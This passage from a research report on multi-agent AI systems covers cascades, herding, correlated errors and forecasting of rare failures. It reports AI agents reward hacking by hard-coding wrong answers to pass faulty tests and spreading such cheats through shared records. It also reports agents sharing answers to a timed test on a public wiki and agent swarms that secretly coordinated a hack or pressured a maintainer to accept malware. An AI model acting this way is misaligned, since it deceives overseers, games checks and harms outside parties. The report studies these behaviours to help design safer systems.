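Counting comments avoids this problem. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) examined more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. During the launch, comments per post followed a clean power law with an exponent of about 2.0. Over the full period, a lognormal distribution or a power law with a cutoff fitted better. An analysis of only the first weeks would have overestimated how far the tail extends.

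The tail also depends on how researchers handle spam. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 0.8% of posts because spam bots had flooded them, and those posts held about half of all stored comments. They also cannot verify how independently the agents acted, because about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts.

Votes were even more concentrated than comments. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes in the first 12 days, where 0 means upvotes are spread equally and 1 means they all go to one recipient. It suggests that public vote counts and lists of trending posts helped cause this by directing attention to what was already popular. Unlike data from a live site, an experiment can separate this effect from differences in quality.

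### Herding on unknown songs

In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered people 48 unknown songs in separate online markets. Some markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. These counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the experiment for 168,480 agents based on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent in turn chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model there were three conditions:

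- **Independent:** 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices.
- **Weak influence:** In eight separate worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. The titles were in random order.
- **Strong influence:** Another eight worlds also sorted the titles by number of recommendations.

The main measure was how far each song's share of recommendations moved from its share in the independent condition. If p is a song's share under influence and q its independent share, the divergence is:

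**D = Σ p ln(p/q)**, summed over all the songs

On average, D was about nine times as high for the models as for the people in Music Lab under weak influence, and four times as high under strong influence. The ratio fell because sorting the songs by popularity affected people more than it affected the models.

These ratios exaggerate how far the shares themselves moved. Suppose two songs would each get half of the recommendations without influence. D is 0.02 if influence makes the split 60 to 40, and 0.19 if it makes the split 80 to 20. The second shift is three times as large as the first, but its D is more than nine times as high. A ninefold divergence therefore corresponds to shifts in popularity that are very roughly three times as large.

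The eight worlds for each model began identically but often ended with different hits, so early chance mattered. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 of them under weak influence.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5 was close to the human level under strong influence, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. This suggests newer models will herd less on simple tasks, but Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, direct communication and incentives to conform could make herding worse.

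People also corrected their early mistakes more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human markets, choices in the second half matched the songs' independent appeal better than choices in the first half. Among the models, the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The comparison is only approximate, because people in Music Lab listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. The finding that influence changes the models' choices does not depend on the comparison with people.

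The same feedback could affect an agent team that votes. If ten reviewers take turns approving or rejecting an invoice and each sees the running count, the last few votes may add little information beyond the first few. Developers could prevent this by hiding the votes until everyone has voted.

### Tipping points that a test of one agent can predict

Chance events early on make it hard to predict which song will become most popular, but researchers can sometimes predict whether a cascade will spread at all. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) placed 1,000 agents in simulated social networks. A few randomly chosen agents first shared a political post. The others decided whether to share it after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it.

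In a sparse network, the final reach of three of the four posts grew smoothly with the number of initial sharers. The reach of the fourth, a post in favor of gun rights, jumped to about 73% of the agents once about 1.6% of them shared it at the start. The difference arose because agents needed less prompting to share the gun-rights post. When tested individually, an agent that followed three accounts, one of which had shared the post, shared the gun-rights post 82% of the time and each of the others at most 23% of the time. A cascade can grow from a small start on a sparse network only if agents often share a post that just one of their contacts has shared.

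Such a test has to reproduce the number of contacts as well as the proportion that shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, agents shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the same proportion, agents shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini predicted the full simulations well, including the tipping points, by using responses measured for each number of contacts. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were often wrong. The agents had no memory and made only one kind of decision, so teams that exchange long messages will be harder to predict.

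### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the spread of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Developers explicitly want to prevent this behavior. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, mostly gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

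When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the record contained a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

To separate the possible causes, Vaid planted the same cheat in many records and changed one feature at a time. The label had a large effect. When the record labeled the cheat as accepted, agents copied it 96% of the time. This fell to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that auditors had later overturned the decision. The cheat itself also had an effect, because it gave agents working code that passed the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. A reviewer that blocks bad work may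 therefore fail to stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it.

Cheating could also begin without a planted example. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among single agents who received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence. This is the study's closest parallel to tuning for a score, since the sentence specified which measure counted, although it did not reward or permit cheating.

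Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were planted to be honest. Cheating among the remaining 191 rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Copying does not explain all of this cheating. About 21 agents (11%) cheated in the first round, but the planted cheater had only six neighbors. A separate experiment found that honest failures also cause cheating, which rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Neighbors may also cheat for a shared reason, so the gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the effect of copying in the networks. The experiments with planted records are better evidence that one agent's cheating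 causes others to cheat.

Several things limited the spread:

- **Early warnings.** When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it had already labeled the cheat as accepted.
- **A fresh start.** Agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem often cheated on the next one in the same conversation, even though its record was empty. They did so 70% of the time, against 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.
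- **The problem.** On a second problem in the network experiment, none of the agents cheated.
- **The model.** Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

One model's good result may not carry over to other settings. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheating far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A similar cascade has occurred without a planted cheat. tbreak, a technology site, describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs. Fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without human prompting.

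A shared record lets agents reuse one another's solutions, which is often why developers provide one. Agents can also pick up an accepted cheat from it, much as Internet routers act on false messages as well as true ones. Vaid did not measure how much the record improved honest work, so the experiments do not show how much performance a team would lose without it.

### What the power laws do and do not show

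The exponent measured for Moltbook does not favor highly optimized tolerance over other explanations. Yee and Koh measured 2.57, which is close to the theory's prediction for a two-dimensional model forest, where the frequency of fires is inversely proportional to their size raised to the power 2.5. But exponents typically lie between 2 and 3 in data of every kind, as Clauset and colleagues note.

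Venkatesh and Cui propose a mechanism in which agents prefer to work on claims that already have activity, so claims that get attention early attract more of it. If x is the activity a claim has accumulated, the chance that an agent chooses it next is proportional to x^β. This mechanism does not depend on tuning, whereas in the forest the tail is heavy because the forester leaves large patches where sparks are rare. Venkatesh and Cui found heavy tails even though they did not tune their agents separately for each topology or task.

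Venkatesh and Cui's own measurements leave some doubt about this mechanism. For GPT-4o-mini, β was 0.16, so a claim with ten times the activity was only about 1.4 times as likely to be chosen. In simple growth models, this kind of attraction produces a power law only when β is close to 1. Something else must contribute, such as the branching they also describe, in which each claim leads to about one further claim on average and small chance differences determine how far a cascade goes.

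Another population gives stronger evidence that copying is enough to cause large cascades. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered they could edit a small public wiki and used it to share answers to a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyzes the complete record of the 1,201 usernames involved. Some pages attracted dozens of agents, but most attracted very few.

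De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simple model. A newcomer creates a page 26% of the time and otherwise edits a page picked at random from the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits. A page with ten of those lines is therefore ten times as likely to be picked as a page with one. Each new edit puts the page back at the top of the list, where the next newcomer can find it.

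| Agents on a page | Share of pages in the data | Share of pages in the model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The simulated agents do not judge whether a page is useful, and nobody optimizes the wiki. The real agents were trying to pass their test, but the model produces the heavy tail without that goal. A similar tail in a tuned team could therefore come from copying, and might have existed before anyone tuned the team.

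The size of a cascade also measures activity, while highly optimized tolerance concerns losses. In the forest these are the same, because a fire's size is the number of trees lost, but in an agent team they can be very different. A cascade of 1,320 messages about the wording of a payment note might waste a few dollars of computing time, while a cascade of two messages could send $2 million to a fraudster.

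In the trials by Venkatesh and Cui, 68% of the runs with the most intense activity failed, compared with about half of all runs. The largest cascades contained many contradictions and few merges, so agents kept opening disagreements without settling them. Hard tasks could cause both the activity and the failures, but the lack of merging seems to do some harm by itself, because task success rose by a relative 2% to 12% when a program made agents merge their work whenever disagreements piled up. Cascade sizes still had a heavy tail afterward, although the very largest cascades became rarer. Performance can therefore improve while the heavy tail remains, so developers need not aim to remove it.

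Groups of agents have also caused real harm. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. A few incidents can show that large losses happen, but they are far too few to show how loss sizes are distributed or whether tuning makes the largest losses more common.

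## When every agent runs on a similar model

Errors and cheating can spread because agents read one another's work. But agents that run on the same model, or on similar ones, can make the same mistake without ever exchanging a message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats herding and shared errors as separate routes to a false consensus because only herding requires agents to see one another's choices.

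Tuning can easily produce shared errors. Suppose the developers of the invoice team try five models in each role, and the same model scores highest at extracting figures, matching orders and reviewing. Using it in all three roles raises the score, but the reviewer will tend to struggle with the same invoices as the workers it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software. If one family of models does every job, it may write a flaw into a program, overlook that flaw when defending the program, and never test for it.

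### The case for redundancy

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, argue that cheap, unreliable agents can form a very reliable system. Their design, from the AI company Lyzr, splits a task into small actions, has several agents attempt each action separately, and chooses from the answers that most of them agree on. If each of n agents errs with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a majority errs is:

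**P = Σ (n choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)**, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, for odd n

If each agent independently errs 5% of the time, a majority vote among five agents reduces the error rate to 0.12%, and a vote among 13 reduces it to about one in a million. In tests on financial documents, support tickets and contracts, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma. Their system started with five agents and added more, up to 13, when the vote was contested.

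The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the paper also assumes that agents that err do not tend to settle on the same wrong answer. The paper's own measurements cast doubt on independence. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that agents always err together, the correlation was 0.42 between attempts by one model, 0.18 when the sampling was more random, and 0.08 between models from different families.

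Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors. With probability ρ all the agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently:

**P(correlated) = (1 − ρ)P + ρp**

| Agents | Errors per million if independent | Errors per million if ρ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1,158 | 5,065 |
| 9 | 33 | 4,031 |
| 13 | 1 | 4,001 |

The shared errors alone come to 4,000 per million, and adding agents does not reduce them. The paper concludes that its design can tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99, but with 13 agents, its own formula puts the error rate above 3.4 per million once the correlation exceeds about 0.00005. The reported result is therefore plausible only if agents that erred together usually gave different wrong answers, or if their errors overlapped less than the formula assumes.

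Agreement among repeated attempts by one model is especially weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, drawn 50 at a time for the same question. The share of answers that agreed was only a weak predictor of whether the majority was right. It was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident.

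### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose that three reviewers read every payment, any one of them can stop it, and each misses 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss a fault with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a type of forged letterhead that their common model accepts as genuine. That cause alone lets through 10% of 1%, or one fault in a thousand. For n reviewers with a miss rate of p, of which a share β has a common cause, the chance that all of them miss a fault is approximately:

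**βp + ((1 − β)p)^n**

In the example, the first term is 1,000 faults per million and the second is less than one. A fourth reviewer would shrink only the second term, so adding one would make almost no difference. Reducing shared causes from 10% of misses to 5% would halve the faults that get through.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, which safety engineers call the beta-factor model, to three agents that vote. The agents read official hazard statements for nine chemicals, about ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 90. The majority vote failed once, when a server error left only two answers to compare. Voting therefore protected the system from its weakest agent but did not improve on its best one. The step that combines the votes can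 also fail, and adding agents does not protect against that. If it failed 5% of the time, most of voting's advantage over Gemini 2.5 Flash would disappear. Nine chemicals are too few to rank the models, but comparing a team with its best member is a stricter test than comparing it with its average member.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Voting still works when agents get the same question wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' wrong answers differ, using existing answers from more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option.

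| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42% |

More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. On HELM, a pair's agreement was about 2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company, and about 5 points higher if either model was one standard deviation more accurate. A designer who picks the two most accurate models from different providers may therefore get less diversity than expected.

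The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally tempting, which is rarely true. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also found cases in which models agreed on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. Faulty answer keys make models' errors look more alike than they are. But a tempting wrong option can still win a vote, whatever makes it tempting. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

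Shared errors also affect reviewers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. The effect was stronger for models from the grading model's own company.

### What mixing models, prompts and tools achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared several ways of making agents differ. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers then combined the programs' outputs by voting in groups of three, and calculated the improvement as a share of what they would expect if the programs' errors were independent.

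| What the three programs shared or varied | Share of the expected improvement if the same | Share if different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, while changing the prompt barely helped. Even mixed groups achieved less than half the improvement that independent agents would achieve, and no combination beat the best single model. The best pair of models was 97% reliable, while the stronger of the two was 98% reliable alone.

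Different coding tools can also produce the same errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defense program and their versions often failed on the same inputs. In the repeat, five coding tools running 23 models produced 48 working versions in three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. When both versions in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools. Many versions made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contained them.

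Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, because a vote can remove an error that only one member makes but not one that two members share. Voting is most useful when nobody knows which agent is best. Here, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, and any of them would have done at least as well as a group. But all 48 had passed the same 200 acceptance tests, so a developer could not have told from those tests which ones to trust.

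Panels of AI judges show similar limits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

**k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)**

With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of judges can be worth more than 2.6. Different prompts and sampling temperatures barely changed the result. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one set of questions and beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found somewhat more independence, with ten judges worth about 3.5 votes, but it also found that the most accurate judges were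 more strongly correlated, even across providers.

The correlation between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%. Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures because some model is likely to guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, the number that every model got wrong rose from 0 to 10. Agents usually have to write their own answers, so their work is closer to the test without options.

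Diversity lowers accuracy when the added models are weaker. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, Chen found that a majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. When the models were about equally good, a mixed group beat repeated attempts by the best model by an average of 2.7 points. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also compared groups of similar ability and found that those selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On the hardest, Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they left more questions unanswered. In the invoice team, a person could handle the unanswered cases.

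### When a better model still reduces joint failures

A designer who uses the best model everywhere can reply that it makes fewer errors. Even if its copies share more of them, there may be fewer joint failures in total. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship for two agents with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ:

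**joint failures = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

If two agents have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, they fail together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). A more accurate model reduces joint failures if its p and ρ give a lower probability than the old model's. For example, two agents that each err 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.3 fail together 3.7% of the time. If a new model halves the error rate to 5%, joint failures decrease as long as the correlation stays below about 0.73. If the new model errs less than 3.7% of the time, joint failures decrease even if its copies always err together, because two agents cannot fail together more often than either fails alone.

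There is evidence that accuracy often matters more than diversity. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and compared the models' written answers with the output of simple classifiers that read their internal activity. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated across models as those in the written answers (0.28 against 0.25), but the classifiers were more accurate. Both members of a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims when classifiers made the judgments, compared with 13.3% for written answers. Pairing classifiers from different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false claims both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

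The results of Kim and colleagues are also compatible with the designer's reply. Their estimates for HELM imply that if both models in an average pair become one standard deviation more accurate, the rate at which they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong rises from 60% to 74%. They still give fewer identical wrong answers overall if the number of questions they both get wrong falls by at least 19%.

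The reply is weaker when the designer is only choosing a reviewer. Suppose the best model is already the worker and errs on 4% of invoices. If a copy of it reviews the work and misses 60% of those errors, 2.4% of invoices go out wrong. A different model that is less accurate overall but misses only 40% of them would reduce this to 1.6%, though it might also send back more correct invoices. The reviewer's value depends on how many of the worker's errors it catches, which testing each model by itself does not measure.

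A system that makes fewer errors in total can still fail in a more dangerous way. If every agent accepts the same forged letterhead, a fraudster who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that one hostile prompt or unusual case could make all the agents in a system fail at once, and that their agreement would look like successful checking. The experiments on shared errors do not measure harm, so designers cannot use them to judge whether the errors a better model prevents would do more harm than the rare large losses its blind spots might cause.

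## How to detect hidden fragility before it causes a loss

A blind spot shared by every agent in a team may cause no trouble for months and then a very large loss. Running the team on more ordinary work before release may therefore fail to reveal it, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than most people expect.

### How little a clean test shows

Suppose the invoice team handles 3,000 test invoices without a serious failure, such as a payment to a fraudster. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives what statisticians call the rule of three:

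**p ≈ 3/n**

After 3,000 clean runs, the developers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At a million invoices a year, that could still mean up to 1,000 serious failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need three million clean runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in how many failures they would cause at scale.

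The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later work. If the team always fails on some invoices, running 300 invoices ten times each gives an n of 300 for that kind of failure, not 3,000, and the bound is 1%.

Running each invoice only once can also miss failures, because a language model's output varies between attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random attempts at each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

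Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such rare outputs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original model's failure rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered single answers, not long exchanges between agents.

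An accurate estimate of how likely a model is to answer one request harmfully may not apply to a slightly different request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. The most dangerous of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised that chance to 19%.

### Comparing a tuned team with an untuned one

Stress makes failures frequent enough to count. A developer can combine the rearrangement test of Carlson and Doyle with a comparison of tuned and untuned teams:

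1. **Keep an untuned copy with an equal budget.** If the tuned team costs more per invoice, spend the difference on something simple in the untuned team, such as a second attempt.
2. **Choose the untuned-for hazards and the measure of loss in advance.**
3. **Run both teams on ordinary work** to find out what the tuning gained.
4. **Change the mix of tasks.** For example, put a third of the invoices in a foreign currency.
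5. **Disable one safeguard that both teams have.** For example, make the reviewer approve everything, in a test environment with no real money.
6. **Replace a tuned part with a generic one.** For example, replace a worker's refined instructions with a plain description of the job. In the untuned team, replace the plain instructions with another plain version.

The table shows invented results, in hours of staff time lost per 1,000 invoices.

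| Test | Untuned team | Tuned team | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 120 | 30 | Tuning improved the team |
| A third in foreign currency | 200 | 150 | The tuned team's losses rose more, but it is still better |
| Reviewer disabled | 180 | 400 | Tuning made the team fragile to this flaw |
| Worker's instructions replaced | 125 | 115 | The tuned team lost most of its advantage and nothing more |

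Only the result with the reviewer disabled is clear evidence that tuning caused fragility. If the tuned team had lost 170 hours in that test, the results would be evidence against fragility to any of the hazards tested. If both teams had lost 400 hours, both would depend dangerously on the reviewer, but tuning would not be the reason. The last row resembles the rewiring of HOTnet.

Large differences in failure rate can be detected with few runs. If, without a reviewer, the untuned team fails on 18% of invoices and the tuned team on 40%, a test with about 60 invoices per team will detect the difference four times out of five. Telling a 3% failure rate from a 5% one takes about 1,500 invoices per team. If a few failures account for most of the hours lost, comparing the average hours lost will take far more runs, so the tester should also compare the largest losses.

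A single tuned team can also be unrepresentative, because an automated search may keep a useful check in one run and drop it in the next. Tuning several copies from the same starting point would show whether the fragility is typical. Shao and colleagues' malware tests before and after AFlow's search are a real example of step 4, but they cover only one search.

### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

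A test without failures still contains near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test query the probability p that the model's answer will show an unwanted behavior. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look safe in a test, but it comes closer to failure than a query with a probability of one in a million. The method extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities:

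1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

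For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means that the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then fail about 1.7% of the time, even though a test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no failures.

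Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

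The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms, but even a small probability matters when a model answers billions of queries.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the test includes the kinds of queries that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be too low when the second assumption fails. Suppose the team nearly always fails on one kind of invoice, which makes up one in 5,000. A test of 1,000 invoices has an 82% chance of containing none of that kind, while 100,000 later invoices will contain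 about 20. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the other invoices, and the forecast doesn't account for those 20.

This also happens with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used real users' prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, for any single deployment prompt, that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, although the test and deployment prompts came at random from the same collection. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

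Forecasts become less accurate when the mix of inputs changes. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt to extract it, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can have very different worst cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise found, across 12 models, that estimates of the chance of extreme resource use depended heavily on the mix of prompts.

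Highly optimized tolerance can make this forecast fail. In the forest with a busy half and a quiet half, only one spark in 1,001 lands among the large patches. A forester who recorded 500 fires would have a 61% chance of seeing only small ones, all the same size, with no sign that a fire 100 times as large was possible. If sparks become rarer gradually across the forest, fire sizes also increase gradually, and extrapolation is more likely to work.

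Schwarzer and Niekum make the forecast more accurate by training the model itself. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 14 in a simple navigation task. But the training needs examples of the rare inputs, and the largest model they tested had only 8 billion parameters. A model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements that the training did not use.

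### Replaying real work

Another remedy is to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write a replacement. Across several GPT-5 models, the predicted rates of unwanted behavior typically differed from the real rates after release by a factor of 1.5, with occasional errors about ten times larger.

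Replay also reduces the chance that a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all the examples from traditional evaluations. OpenAI extended the method to coding agents using 120,000 recorded runs. A second model imitated the agents' tool responses, so the agents could not change live systems. In the best version, a model that tried to tell simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance.

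However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Old traffic may also differ from what users do with a more capable model. The invoice team's developers could replay last year's invoices, but they would have none from a subsidiary the company bought later.

### Looking for harm that accelerates

A system can cope well with moderate stress and fail abruptly under slightly more. A simple check uses three measurements. Let f(x) be the harm at stress level x, and let d be a change in stress. Then calculate:

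**f(x + d) + f(x − d) − 2f(x)**

If harm rises in a straight line as stress increases, the result is zero. A positive result means that the curve is convex: harm accelerates, so an increase in stress does more damage than an equal decrease prevents.

In the invented example below, the stress is the share of unfamiliar invoices, and the harm is staff hours lost per day.

| Team | 10% unfamiliar | 20% unfamiliar | 30% unfamiliar | Result of the check |
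|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Tuned | 2 | 4 | 30 | 24 |

When a steady 20% of invoices are unfamiliar, the tuned team loses a third as many hours as the untuned team. When the share alternates between 10% and 30%, the average is still 20%, but the tuned team loses 16 hours a day and the untuned team loses 12. A tester who measured only the average level of stress would choose the wrong team for the varying conditions.

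The result of the check depends on which stress levels are tested. In the complete network of four banks, one bank fails after any loss between $10 million and $40 million, and all four fail after a larger one. With x at $25 million and d at $10 million, one bank fails at all three points, so the result is zero. With x at $35 million, the highest point passes $40 million and the result is 3. The curve is flat again once all four banks have failed, so a tester should repeat the check at several levels. The result is also sensitive to noise. If each of the three measurements has a margin of error of 3 hours, the result has a margin of error of about 7 hours.

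*When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) measured how five agent architectures responded to stress, but not whether harm accelerated. The study gave a single agent and four kinds of team 50 prompts about bank risk, plus 500 stressed versions made by adding contradictions, extra detail, ambiguity and outdated information. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

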